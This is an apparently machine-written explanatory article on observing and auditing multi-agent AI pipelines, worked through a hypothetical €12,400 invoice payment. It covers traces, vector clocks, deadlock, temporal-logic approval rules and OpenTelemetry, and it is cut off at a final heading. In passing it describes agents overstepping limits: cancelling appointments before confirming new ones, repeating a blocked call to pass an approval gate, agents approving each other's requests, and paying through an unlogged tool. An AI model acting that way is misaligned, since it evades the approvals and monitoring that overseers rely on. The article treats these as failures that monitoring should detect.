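# Observing multi-agent AI workflows: state changes, retries, failures and human approvals

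## Agent pipelines and the records they leave

A multi-agent pipeline combines several AI agents, their software tools and often human checks, with the output of one step feeding another. An *agent* is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses the next step and can call tools, for example to search a database or order a payment. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the pipeline behind the research feature of its chatbot, Claude. A lead agent plans the work, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and passes their findings to a final agent that adds the citations.

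People who run a pipeline need to see what it is doing and what it has done. If a payment goes out twice, or an auditor asks who agreed to a transfer, somebody has to reconstruct events from whatever records the software kept. Engineers have done this with ordinary business software for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1999), which an industry body wrote for office automation, defines state, transition and branch in ways that still apply, but it has no entry for a retry, a failure or an approval gate.

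### An invoice for €12,400

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through four agents. The Intake agent reads an invoice for €12,400 and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number. The Checker agent compares these with the purchase order. The Payer agent sends the money through the bank, and the Notifier agent writes to the supplier. Company policy requires a finance officer to approve any payment above €10,000, so the Payer must wait for approval before paying this invoice.

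A *run* is one execution of the pipeline, from the arrival of the invoice to the end of the work. Its *state* is its status at a given moment. The Workflow Management Coalition lists some common states, including "running", "suspended" (nothing further starts until somebody or something resumes the run), "complete" and "terminated", and notes that each product has its own set. A *state transition* is a recorded change from one state to another. When the Checker finishes and the system asks the finance officer for a decision, the run moves from "running" to "waiting for approval".

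A *branch* is a point where the run can continue in one of several ways. This pipeline has two. If the invoice matches the order, the run continues towards payment; otherwise, it goes to a clerk. If the amount exceeds €10,000, the run goes to the finance officer before payment. A *dependency* is a step's need for something that another step or person must supply. The Payer depends on the Checker's result and the officer's decision, and the Notifier depends on the Payer.

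The connection to the bank may drop after the Payer sends its instruction but before an answer comes back. A *retry*, which is a further attempt at a step whose earlier attempt failed or gave no answer, could then pay the supplier twice, because the bank may have received the first instruction. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with the request so that repeating the request does not repeat the payment. Other errors should not be retried. If the supplier has closed the account, every attempt will fail, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that retrying such errors only delays the person who could resolve them.

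A step has *failed* when it has not produced the result its task requires. Software reports some failures with an error code or a timeout. Others produce no signal, and these silent failures cause much of the trouble described below.

A *blocked step* cannot proceed until something else happens, such as a message arriving, a resource becoming free or a person making a decision. Blocking can be normal, as when the Payer waits for the finance officer to return from lunch, but it can also be a fault. Bovkun's *AI observability for production* gives the example of a coordinating agent that waits for a specialist agent, which in turn waits for a tool that has silently timed out. Neither agent reports an error, and the only outward sign is that everything takes longer, so from a distance the fault looks the same as the Payer's normal wait. Anthropic's research system has a milder version of the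 problem, since its lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish and one slow search can hold up the whole run.

Last, an *approval gate* is a point that a run may pass only after an authorised person approves a stated action. A colleague in sales cannot approve a payment, because they have no authority over payments. If the finance officer approves a payment of €12,400 to one account, that approval does not cover a payment of the same amount to another account.

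### Six records of one run

By the time the supplier has its money, the run can have left six kinds of record.

- *Traces* come from the agents' own software. A trace links the records of all operations in a run, and each timed operation in it, such as a model call or a tool call, is a *span*. A trace can answer which agent called which tool, in what order, and how long each call took.
- The *event history* comes from the workflow engine, the program that starts, schedules and resumes the steps. It is an ordered list to which the engine only ever adds entries, and from which it can rebuild the state of the run. It can answer how many attempts a step has had and what the run is waiting for.
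- *Checkpoints* are saved copies of a run's state from which it can resume. The engine writes them, or the framework in which developers built the agents. They can answer what information an agent had when it acted: Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, count the agent's memory, its environment and its intermediate results among the contents.
- *Message logs* contain what the agents wrote to one another and to outsiders. The framework or the mail system writes them. They can answer whether the account number that the Intake agent read is the one that reached the Payer.
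- The *approval record* comes from the system in which the finance officer decides. It should answer who approved what, when and under which rule. Microsoft's *Configure audit workflows for regulated decisions* builds a monthly summary from records of this kind, with fields for the decision, the agent, a scrambled form of the approver's identity and the minutes that the review took.
- The *bank's own log* comes from the bank. It can answer whether money left the account, how much, when and to whom. It contains nothing about the purchase order or the reasons for paying.

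These records are of limited use without a shared identifier to link them. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, stored every event of a three-agent system with a run identifier, a time, an event type, the agent's role and the content, which was enough to compute all their warnings and measurements afterwards. Records in real installations are often harder to link. AWS lists as a common fault that tracing stops where one application hands over to another or where a message enters a queue, so engineers have to match the logs by hand. In the invoice pipeline, they might have to match a payment instruction to a bank entry by amount and time of day, which fails if two invoices for €12,400 arrive on the same morning.

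The records also differ in how independent they are. The program being observed produces its own trace, so if the Payer's developers forgot to add tracing to one tool, calls to that tool leave no span. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that current monitoring products for agents concentrate on what the instrumented application reports, and discusses systems that also collect evidence from the operating system, outside the agent's program. The bank's log is more independent because the company cannot write to it. If the trace contains a successful payment and the bank has no matching entry, the bank's log is the better evidence of whether the money moved.

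### What a model changes

In the workflow systems of 1999, designers wrote the condition for each branch into the process definition as a logical expression, which the engine evaluated during the run. Anyone with the definition and the data could repeat the evaluation and get the same branch. In the multi-agent systems that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *MAESTRO*, a test suite for such systems, a language model's output determines the next step at run time. The difference is one of degree, since the Workflow Management Coalition also recognised "ad-hoc" workflows whose rules people could change while the process ran.

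Both kinds of branch occur in the invoice pipeline. The approval gate uses ordinary code to test whether 12,400 is greater than 10,000, and the result is the same every time. The Checker, however, may have to judge whether "site works, phase 2" on the invoice is the same thing as "drainage, north car park" on the order, and that judgment leaves no expression that an auditor could evaluate again. The closest thing to a reason is the model's free-text explanation, which is also model output and may not reflect what produced the choice. Standard records don't supply the reason either. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that spans in the widely used OpenTelemetry format capture neither the reasoning behind a step nor the freshness of the stored information it relied on. A company may also have good reason not to read the text. Anthropic monitors its agents' patterns of decision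 and interaction without monitoring the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy.

The auditor also can't rely on running the invoice through again to see what happened, because the agents may behave differently the second time. Ma and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared the runs of each system in pairs. They divided the number of agent-to-agent links that occurred in both runs by the number that occurred in either, and got 0.86 on average, where 1 means identical. To compare order, they divided the length of the longest sequence of calls common to both runs by the length of the longer run, and got 0.65. So the agents mostly communicated with the same partners in both runs, but the order varied more. One travel-planning system scored 1 on both measures because its designers had made the agents speak in fixed turns, which suggests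 that much of the variation depends on design.

Studies that held the input fixed for single agents also found variation. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put each of 200 questions to four models ten times and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Over 1,140 runs, the order of tool calls was fairly stable (a similarity of 0.87). The arguments passed to the tools were less stable (0.69), and the final wording matched in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments benign because it was not significantly related to task success. That is plausible for search terms, but less so for payments, where the arguments are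 the amount and the account number.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 with settings that leave some randomness in word choice, and the exact figures will not apply to newer models. Turning the randomness off does not remove the problem, because small differences in floating-point arithmetic and hardware can still lead an agent to take different steps, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026). A second run is therefore a new event, and an investigator can learn what happened in the first run only from records made during it.

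An agent run can end without an error and still be wrong. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with conventional networked services, whose errors are typically explicit and come with codes. The silent failures it lists include agents that go round in circles, tools that return unexpected results and answers that omit what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, even though every span in the trace completes successfully.

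Such cases seem to be common, at least with the models that researchers have tested. About 75% of the failures that Ma and colleagues recorded gave no error signal. In the system of Li and colleagues, 98 of 165 runs ended with an answer that the coordinating agent marked as usable. Another language model graded a sample of 30 of these answers and judged 12 correct. The sample is small and the grading was automated, but a "finished" status is weak evidence that the answer is right.

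A run can also succeed despite errors along the way. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 traces, most of them from older models, for local errors such as a failed tool call or an invented fact. They found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Many of these errors did no lasting harm because an agent corrected them or worked around them.

When an error does matter, its effects may surface late. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent whose command to change directory failed at step 2 without producing any output. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong place, and the first visible sign of trouble came at step 23. The same could happen in the invoice pipeline. If the Intake agent misreads one digit of the account number and the wrong number belongs to a real account, the payment succeeds,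 the Notifier sends its letter, and the first sign of the error may be a reminder from the supplier weeks later.

Checking only the final result is therefore not enough. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) argue in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* that testers must also examine intermediate states and decision points, such as the choice of a tool. Testers then need something to compare these with. Pathak and colleagues asked experts to write down the expected path for each request, and treated any second call to the same agent or tool as a fault. By that rule, the Payer's sensible retry after a dropped connection would be a fault. Anthropic's engineers are less strict about the path, because their agents often reach a good answer by different valid routes.

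### What happened, why, and whether the rules allowed it

An investigator examining the invoice run may want to know what happened. If they are complete, the traces, the event history and the bank's log can together show that the Payer made two attempts, that the second succeeded at 14:02, and that €12,400 went to a certain account.

It is harder to establish why something happened. The investigator may want to know why the Checker accepted the invoice, or which agent introduced a wrong account number. Identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail is called *failure attribution*, and it requires the contents of messages and checkpoints as well as the order of events. Even an experiment can mislead. When Huang and colleagues restarted failed runs of one mathematics system from the point of a local error, without changing anything, about 42% produced the right answer. An engineer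 who had changed a prompt before restarting might have wrongly credited that change.

Whether an agent's action was allowed depends on the rules and on who had authority, as well as on what happened. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that must keep a patient's old appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first, but every call returns a success code. They also ran 96 trials on small simulated workflows, with mistakes planted in three quarters of them. Letting the agent repair its work after a failed final check made the end result correct in 99% of trials, but in half of all trials the agent had still done something unsafe along the way, such as changing the wrong customer's order.

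The invoice pipeline can have the same gap. If the Payer sends €12,400 to the right supplier, for goods that arrived, without asking the finance officer, the payment breaks the company's rule even though no step reports an error and nobody loses money. If the officer approves an invoice for goods that never came, the approval record will still be in order.

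## Formal models of order, blocking and approval

A program can check much of what an auditor wants to know about a run if the log contains the right facts. Most of the theory comes from older work on databases, networks and office workflows, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to agents. In the example log below, a site manager has ordered work for €12,400, a finance officer approves the payment, and the bank does not respond to the first payment instruction.

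| No. | Recorded by | Local clock | Event | Receives from | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | 13:40:02 | Sends invoice data to the Checker; requester: site manager | | [1,0,0,0,0] |
| 2 | Checker | 13:40:01 | Receives the data | 1 | [1,1,0,0,0] |
| 3 | Checker | 13:41:20 | Reports a match to the Payer | | [1,2,0,0,0] |
| 4 | Payer | 13:41:23 | Receives the report | 3 | [1,2,1,0,0] |
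| 5 | Payer | 13:41:25 | Requests approval of action 7c1e | | [1,2,2,0,0] |
| 6 | Approval system | 13:41:26 | Receives the request | 5 | [1,2,2,1,0] |
| 7 | Intake | 13:58:07 | Notes that a similar invoice arrived last month | | [2,0,0,0,0] |
| 8 | Approval system | 13:58:09 | Finance officer approves action 7c1e; approval A-31, valid until 17:00 | | [1,2,2,2,0] |
| 9 | Payer | 13:58:12 | Receives A-31 | 8 | [1,2,3,2,0] |
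| 10 | Payer | 13:58:15 | Attempts payment: action 7c1e, approval A-31, key K-88; no answer | | [1,2,4,2,0] |
| 11 | Payer | 14:02:00 | Attempts payment: action 7c1e, approval A-31, key K-88; bank confirms | | [1,2,5,2,0] |
| 12 | Payer | 14:02:03 | Sends confirmation to the Notifier | | [1,2,6,2,0] |
| 13 | Notifier | 14:02:04 | Receives the confirmation and writes to the supplier | 12 | [1,2,6,2,1] |

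The code 7c1e is a *digest*, a short value that a program computes from the amount, the account and the invoice number. In practice, it changes whenever any of them does. K-88 is the idempotency key. The approval system is the program in which the officer decides. The last column holds vector clocks, which record order without relying on the time of day.

### State as a function of events

A workflow engine can rebuild a run's state from its event history because the state is a function of the events. Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined a *state machine* by a set of states, a set of commands, and a function that gives the next state for each command and current state. In a log, the events take the place of the commands. If s₀ is the starting state and e₁, e₂ and so on are the events, then

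sₙ = δ(sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where δ is the table of permitted moves. For invoices above €10,000, the table might be:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| checking | Checker reports a match | matched |
| checking | Checker reports a mismatch | with clerk |
| matched | Payer requests approval | waiting for approval |
| waiting for approval | officer approves | approved |
| waiting for approval | officer refuses | refused |
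| approved, or payment unclear | payment attempt, no answer | payment unclear |
| approved, or payment unclear | payment attempt, bank confirms | paid |
| paid | Notifier writes to the supplier | complete |

Other events, such as receiving a message, do not change the state. If an event from the table occurs in a state that has no row for it, the transition is illegal.

Event 1 starts the run in "checking". Event 3 moves it to "matched", event 5 to "waiting for approval", event 8 to "approved", event 10 to "payment unclear", event 11 to "paid" and event 13 to "complete". Each move has a row, so the log passes. If the Payer had paid without asking for approval, its first attempt would have come while the run was in "matched", and the check would have failed there. The retry passes because the first attempt's outcome was unclear, but a third payment attempt after event 11 would fail.

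The table doesn't include the account number or who the approver was, so a payment to the wrong account can pass. It also assumes the order of the events without checking it.

### Which agent acted first

Sorting the events by time can put them in the wrong order, because the five programs may run on five machines, each with its own clock. In the log, the Checker received the invoice data a second before the Intake agent sent them, so at least one clock was wrong. Lamport gave about one part in a million as the typical error of a crystal-controlled clock, and at that rate two clocks can drift apart by a second in six days if nobody resets them. If the approval system's clock had been ten seconds fast, it would have stamped the approval 13:58:19, four seconds after the first payment attempt, and a check that sorted by time would have reported a payment without approval. A slow clock could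 also hide a real violation.

Lamport's solution was to define order without clocks. An event a *happened before* an event b if one of three conditions holds:

1. Both occurred in the same process, and a came first.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Event a happened before event b if a could have influenced b. If neither happened before the other, the two are *concurrent*, and there is no answer to which came first.

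Events 7 and 8 are such a pair. According to the timestamps, the Intake agent noted two seconds before the approval that a similar invoice had arrived last month. No chain of messages leads from the note to the approval, so the note cannot have reached the officer through the pipeline. An auditor who looked only at the timestamps might conclude that the officer had ignored a warning about a possible double bill.

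Better clocks would help with only part of this. Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a database that represents the time as an interval between the earliest and latest possible values. The interval's width depends on network delay and clock drift. If both clocks in the example were accurate to within three seconds, the note would fall between 13:58:04 and 13:58:10 and the approval between 13:58:06 and 13:58:12. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which event came first. Intervals that don't overlap do show the order, but even if the note came first, the officer may not have seen it.

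*Vector clocks* let a program test the happened-before relation directly. Each process keeps a vector of counters, one for every process in the system. In the log above, the five counters stand for Intake, Checker, Payer, approval system and Notifier. Schwarz and Mattern (1992) set out the rules in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*. All counters start at zero, and a process adds one to its own counter at each of its events. It attaches its vector to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises each of its counters to the matching value in the message if that value is higher. At event 9, for example, the Payer receives the approval with the vector [1,2,2,2,0]. The Payer's own vector goes from [1,2,2,0,0] to [1,2,3,0,0] for the new event, and then to [1,2,3,2,0] because the approval's fourth counter is higher.

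Schwarz and Mattern proved that event a happened before event b exactly when no counter in a's vector is higher than the matching counter in b's, and at least one is lower. The approval's vector is [1,2,2,2,0] and the first payment attempt's is [1,2,4,2,0], so the approval happened before the payment attempt, whatever the clocks show. The note's vector is [2,0,0,0,0]. Its first counter is higher than the approval's and its second is lower, so the note and the approval are concurrent.

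Lamport had proposed a single counter per process, which requires less data and never puts an effect before its cause. It would number the note 2 and the approval 7, but the lower number does not mean that the note influenced the approval. Schwarz and Mattern point out that such numbers cannot prove that two events are independent.

The agents do not have to carry vectors while they work. A program can rebuild them afterwards from a log that records each process's events in sequence and links each receipt to the matching send. The "Receives from" column supplies those links, which timestamps alone would not.

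*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a simpler form of the same idea, used at Google. A program always sends a request before the server receives it and gets the answer after the server replies, so the program's timestamps for sending and receiving limit when the server could have done its work.

### Waiting and deadlock

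Order also matters for steps that have not happened yet. A *wait-for graph* has a node for each agent, step or person, and an arrow from A to B if A is waiting for B. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating language-model agents, checks this graph at every time step and has the coordinator replan if the arrows form a cycle.

When each blocked step waits for one particular other step, a cycle means deadlock. For example, the Checker may be waiting for the Intake agent to reread a smudged order number while the Intake agent waits for the Checker to name the order. Neither can proceed unless something outside the cycle intervenes. Without a cycle, there is no deadlock, because the graph is finite and following the arrows from any blocked step eventually leads to a node that isn't waiting and can still act.

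At 13:50, the Notifier was waiting for the Payer, and the Payer was waiting for the finance officer, who was not waiting for anyone. The graph has no cycle, so the run was not deadlocked, and it still would not have been if the officer had taken days to decide instead of 17 minutes. Bovkun's stalled pipeline is not a deadlock either. Following the arrows in its graph leads to the tool that timed out, which is where an engineer should look.

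The graph cannot show whether the node at the end of a chain will ever act. Lamport remarked that, without physical time, there is no way to distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing. Users conclude that a system has crashed because they have waited too long, and timeouts make the same judgment automatically.

A cycle does not always mean deadlock when any one of several others could unblock a step. Suppose two finance officers can approve the payment, and the first has sent the Payer a question and is waiting for the answer. The Payer and the first officer form a cycle, but the second officer can still approve. Knapp (1987) treats these cases as separate models of deadlock, and Florida State University's *Lecture #9* notes that in some of them a cycle is necessary for deadlock but not sufficient. When any one approval is enough, the pattern to look for is a *knot*, a group of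 nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows but cannot reach any node outside the group.

A monitor can also detect deadlocks that never existed. If it combines a record of the Checker waiting for Intake with a later record of Intake waiting for the Checker, it may show a cycle even though the first wait ended before the second began. Schwarz and Mattern call these phantom deadlocks. To avoid them, the monitor must take snapshots that respect the happened-before relation, which means that a snapshot containing an event also contains every event that happened before it.

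Language model agents can also block a workflow by choosing to wait. *DPBench* (2026) had groups of five agents compete for shared resources, acting at the same time and without communicating. Depending on the model, between 25.0% (GPT-5.2) and 90.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs ended in deadlock. The models tested have since been superseded. The agents often chose to wait by default, and the classic pattern, in which each agent holds what the next one needs, did not explain their behaviour. A search for cycles may miss this kind of standstill, because an agent that chooses to wait may not be waiting for any particular agent.

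### The approval rule

*Temporal logic* is ordinary logic with added operators for time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the dominant language for specifying how agents should behave, and gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access). G means "at every point in the run", so the formula forbids access to data whenever the agent has not proved its identity.

A first attempt at the approval rule would be G(pay → O approve), where O means "now or at some earlier point". This is much too weak, since one approval of a €50 taxi fare would cover every later payment. The rule needs to refer to particular payments, people and approvals:

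```
G ∀ k,a,d,r,t :  pay(k,a,d,r,t)  →

   ∃ p,e : ( O [ approve(a,p,d,e) ∧ may(p,d) ]  ∧  p ≠ r  ∧  t ≤ e )

   ∧  ∀ k′,d′,r′,t′ : ( O pay(k′,a,d′,r′,t′)  →  k′ = k )
```

Here pay(k,a,d,r,t) is a payment attempt at time t with idempotency key k, under approval a, for the action with digest d, which person r requested. The term approve(a,p,d,e) means that person p gives approval a for the action with digest d, valid until time e, and may(p,d) means that p has authority to approve that action. In plain words, every payment must have an earlier, unexpired approval for exactly the same action, and no other payment may have used that approval. The approver must be someone other than the requester who had the authority at the time.

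The last line of the formula compares idempotency keys so that a retry counts as the same payment. Without this, the Payer would need a new approval every time the connection dropped.

Events 10 and 11 both pass. Both cite A-31, and the vectors show that the officer gave that approval, in event 8, before either event happened. The digest is 7c1e throughout. The finance officer has authority over payments of this size and is not the site manager. Both attempts came well before 17:00 and used K-88. Checking authority requires a source outside the log that lists who could approve what on that day. Only expiry depends on the time of day, so inaccurate clocks would again be a problem for an attempt within a few seconds of the deadline.

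In a variant of event 11, the Payer rebuilds the payment instruction for the retry and gets one digit of the account number wrong, so the digest becomes b20f. The state machine still accepts the run, the events are still in a permitted order, and nothing is blocked. The approval check fails because A-31 covers 7c1e and nobody approved b20f. If the Payer had instead kept the digest but used a new key, K-89, the check would fail on the last line because A-31 would have been used for two payments.

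The formula refers only to the present and the past, so a program can evaluate it just before a payment and stop the payment if the formula is false. A rule that every invoice must eventually lead to a payment or a refusal cannot be checked this way, because an unfinished log cannot refute it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules both to score finished runs and to check tool calls before they happen, but it has to leave rules about what must eventually happen until the end of the run.

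The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that plain past-time logic has no arithmetic and is not suited to averages or rates over a moving window. For example, a company would need a richer language with sums and counts to calculate what share of requests an officer had refused in the past week.

The word "earlier" also needs a precise definition when approvals can be withdrawn. If the officer withdraws A-31 at 14:01:50, the message may still be in transit when the Payer retries at 14:02:00. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a similar case in which one agent tests a software patch, a second scans it for security flaws and a third decides whether to merge it. The third agent may merge only if the latest test and scan results to reach it are both passes for the same version of the patch. If a later failure is still in transit,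 this rule permits the merge, whereas a monitor that sorted all messages by sending time would block it.

Bollig's reading is right for judging whether the Payer did anything wrong, since the Payer could not have known about the withdrawal. But it does little to help the officer. If a company wants withdrawals to take effect at once, it has to make the Payer check the approval system immediately before paying.

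Bollig gave a computer-checked proof that each agent's local check gives the same answer as the rule's formal definition. The overhead was small in the patch example, at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and about 1.2 kilobytes of extra data per message. In a scaling test with another formula, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. A rule can still be written incorrectly. Bollig had a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra write a rule with "since" from a prose description. In one of three runs, the coding agent first applied it to the wrong agent's history and found the mistake only through its own tests.

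### Comparing the log with the permitted process

The approval rule covers one kind of step, while *conformance checking* compares a whole log with a model of the permitted process and finds where they differ. It comes from process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) names three main groups of techniques. Rule-based methods test a list of statements, such as "a request comes before an approval". Token replay moves markers through a diagram of the process and counts the events that occur when no marker is in the right place. Alignment finds the permitted run closest to the log and lists the differences.

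For the invoice, the permitted run is a match, an approval request, an approval, one or more payment attempts with only the last confirmed, and a letter. The original log fits this run exactly, leaving aside the note and the messages between programs. If event 8 were missing, alignment would find one difference, a missing approval between events 5 and 10. This is more useful to an investigator than the state machine's result, which shows only that event 10 was illegal. The log with the altered digest would still fit perfectly, because this process model contains steps but not account numbers.

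*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) applies the method to traces, which many organisations already collect, and requires that every mandatory operation appears and no forbidden one does. Which operations are mandatory depends on the case, since an invoice for €9,000 needs no approval. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore work out which obligations apply to a request before they compare anything. When they supplied correct graphs of the expected and actual steps, their method located every planted fault, while language models that judged the same material missed many. Results were less reliable when a language model had to extract the graphs, and they say that the method does not guarantee compliance. For a fixed payment procedure, a person can write the expected steps once, so a language model does not have to extract them.

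Rules that are too general cause a different problem, which is false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded tool calls against temporal-logic formulas. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), their generic obligations raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, an accounts department that handled 200 invoices a day would have to investigate almost 60 false alarms daily. The approval rule should do better because it is specific to one company's payments, but only a test on real logs would show by how much.

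Elkoussy and Perez tested what happens when such checks act during the run. They gave seven models synthetic tasks with up to 50 required tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Every model was weakest at keeping the calls in the right overall order. Blocking a wrong call with a warning improved compliance in five models, but the other two, both strong models, did slightly worse. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four models, because the agents had no chance to recover. In the warning setting, an agent could get a blocked call through by repeating it with the same arguments. That may be reasonable for a coding assistant, but an approval gate is useless if an agent can pass it by repeating the call.

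The log must also record who started each action. *CXBench* (2026), a test of agents in regulated customer service, numbers its events to check their order and distinguishes calls that the agent requested from submissions that the surrounding software made on its own. Their effects can look identical, but the distinction matters when judging whether the agent had the authority to act.

### Separation of duty

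The condition p ≠ r in the approval rule is a *separation-of-duty* constraint, which requires different people to carry out different parts of a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The idea comes from accounting, and *AuthorityLens* (2026) traces its technical form to work by Clark and Wilson in 1987. A company can apply the constraint to roles, by never letting one person both order work and approve payments, or to single runs, by letting a finance officer do both on different days but never for the same invoice. The formula expresses the second version, and a log can show whether it holds only if the requester's name is kept from event 1 to the payment. If the log named the Payer as the requester, every human approver would pass, even one approving their own order.

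The constraint can also block a run permanently. If the company has only one finance officer, and that officer ordered the work, nobody is permitted to approve the invoice. The wait-for graph would look the same as it did at 13:50, with the Payer waiting for a person who was not waiting for anyone. To find the problem, a program has to compare the constraint with the list of authorised people, preferably before the run starts.

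Agents make it less clear what counts as a different party. AuthorityLens treats the user, the assistant and a reviewing language model as distinct participants, so adding a model as reviewer increases its measure of separation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites an objection from industry that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can do so by routing them through one another. If the Checker approved the Payer's request, p ≠ r would hold because the two identifiers differ, even if both agents ran on the same model and had read the same misleading invoice. A reviewing model may still catch mistakes, but it should not count as the second person when a rule requires one, so may(p,d) in the formula should be true only for people.

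Some designs build the separation into the software. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend their own abilities, an agent can give permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, and only humans can give some approvals. The system also supports a pattern in which no party both writes and runs a program, and the approval identifies the program's exact bytes. The invoice rule uses the digest for the same purpose.

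### Events missing from the log

None of these checks proves anything about events that nobody logged. Suppose the Payer can also reach the bank through a tool that writes no records, and uses it to send another €12,400. The log still contains the same 13 events and passes every check. Sigelman and colleagues had the same problem at Google, where they could only estimate how many programs their tracing system covered, because it could not detect programs that produced no trace information.

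The approval check looks for an approval for each recorded payment, so a missing approval record raises a false alarm, which somebody will probably investigate, while a missing payment record raises no alarm. Numbering each program's events, as CXBench does, can reveal a deleted entry through the gap it leaves in the sequence, but it can't reveal an event that never received a number.

Messages outside the system cause a similar problem for order. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no record of the call. In the invoice run, a colleague could have seen the Intake agent's note and phoned the finance officer before the approval. The vectors would still show the note and the approval as concurrent, and the auditor would wrongly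 conclude that the officer had not been warned. The company can at least compare its log of the payments with the bank's.

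## How tracing standards record agents' steps and messages

Programs usually use distributed tracing, which goes back to Google's Dapper (2010), to collect the links between sent and received messages. The open-source OpenTelemetry project publishes a tracing format, software and naming rules.

### Identifiers and context

When the invoice arrives, the program that runs the pipeline opens a span for the whole run. It generates a random *trace ID*, which every later span in the run will share, and a *span ID* for this span alone. Each later operation gets its own span ID and also stores the ID of its *parent*, the span that started it. Three spans from the invoice run might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

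| Span | Recorded by | Trace ID | Span ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | pipeline program | 5f3c… | 10aa… | none |
| Payer's work | Payer | 5f3c… | 3a9d… | 10aa… |
| Call to the bank | bank connector | 5f3c… | 77e0… | 3a9d… |

These programs may run on different machines, so each sender attaches the identifiers to its message. This attachment is the *context*, and the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a format for it called Trace Context. The Payer's request to the bank connector would include this line:

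```
traceparent: 00-5f3c9a7e1b2d4c6080a1b3c5d7e9f012-3a9d5e7f10b2c4d6-01
```

The parts are the format version, the trace ID, the sender's span ID and a flag that shows whether the sender is recording this run. The connector opens a span with the same trace ID and 3a9d… as its parent. When a span ends, the program that recorded it sends it to a central store. The store groups spans by trace ID and arranges them in a tree by parent ID, which doesn't require accurate clocks.

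If one program drops the context, the next one starts a new trace, and the run splits into two unconnected trees. This can easily happen between an agent and its tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and other software. OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing Trace Context across MCP, but Wang (2026) warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that not every MCP implementation follows them.

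Traces can also record links between calls in a form that few tools can read. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes this problem in the AI software of Drupal, a system for running websites. The software stored the relations between calls in text tags with undocumented prefixes. Every dashboard had to parse the tags and rebuild the grouping itself, and existing tools did not read new prefixes when developers introduced them.

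A trace tree can be correct and still leave out part of what happened. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity* covers an agent framework in which an agent can delegate work to another program and pass along the trace context, so that program's spans appear under the original task. If that program delegates again, the software does not record which delegation led to the new one, and the new span appears directly under the task. An investigator would see that both delegations belonged to the task, but not that the first led to the second.

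### Links between spans

A parent-child relation suits a request whose sender waits for the answer. The Payer calls the bank connector and waits for its reply, so the connector's span fits inside the Payer's. But agents often send messages without waiting. The Intake agent, for example, passes the invoice data to the Checker and finishes. If every message created a child span, the Checker's work would appear under the Intake agent's, the Payer's under the Checker's and the Notifier's under the Payer's. The Notifier's letter to the supplier would then be three levels below the Intake agent, which had finished reading the invoice 22 minutes earlier.

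A *span link* avoids this. It is a reference from one span to another, in the same trace or a different one. The Checker's span can have the whole run as its parent and a link to the span of the Intake agent, which supplied its data.

Links are also needed when a step has several causes, because a span can have only one parent. If the finance officer approves five invoices with one click, the approval's span can link to the separate traces of all five runs. Links can also connect traces across a long wait. Tracing tools generally expect traces to finish within minutes, so when the officer decides on Monday about an invoice from Friday, developers may prefer to end the first trace on Friday and start a second one on Monday that links back to it.

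Parent IDs and links both give some information about order without relying on clocks. A program can send a span's identifiers only after opening the span, so a link proves that the earlier span had begun, but not that it had ended. If the payment's span links to the approval request's span, somebody had asked for a decision before the payment, but the officer may not have made one yet.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

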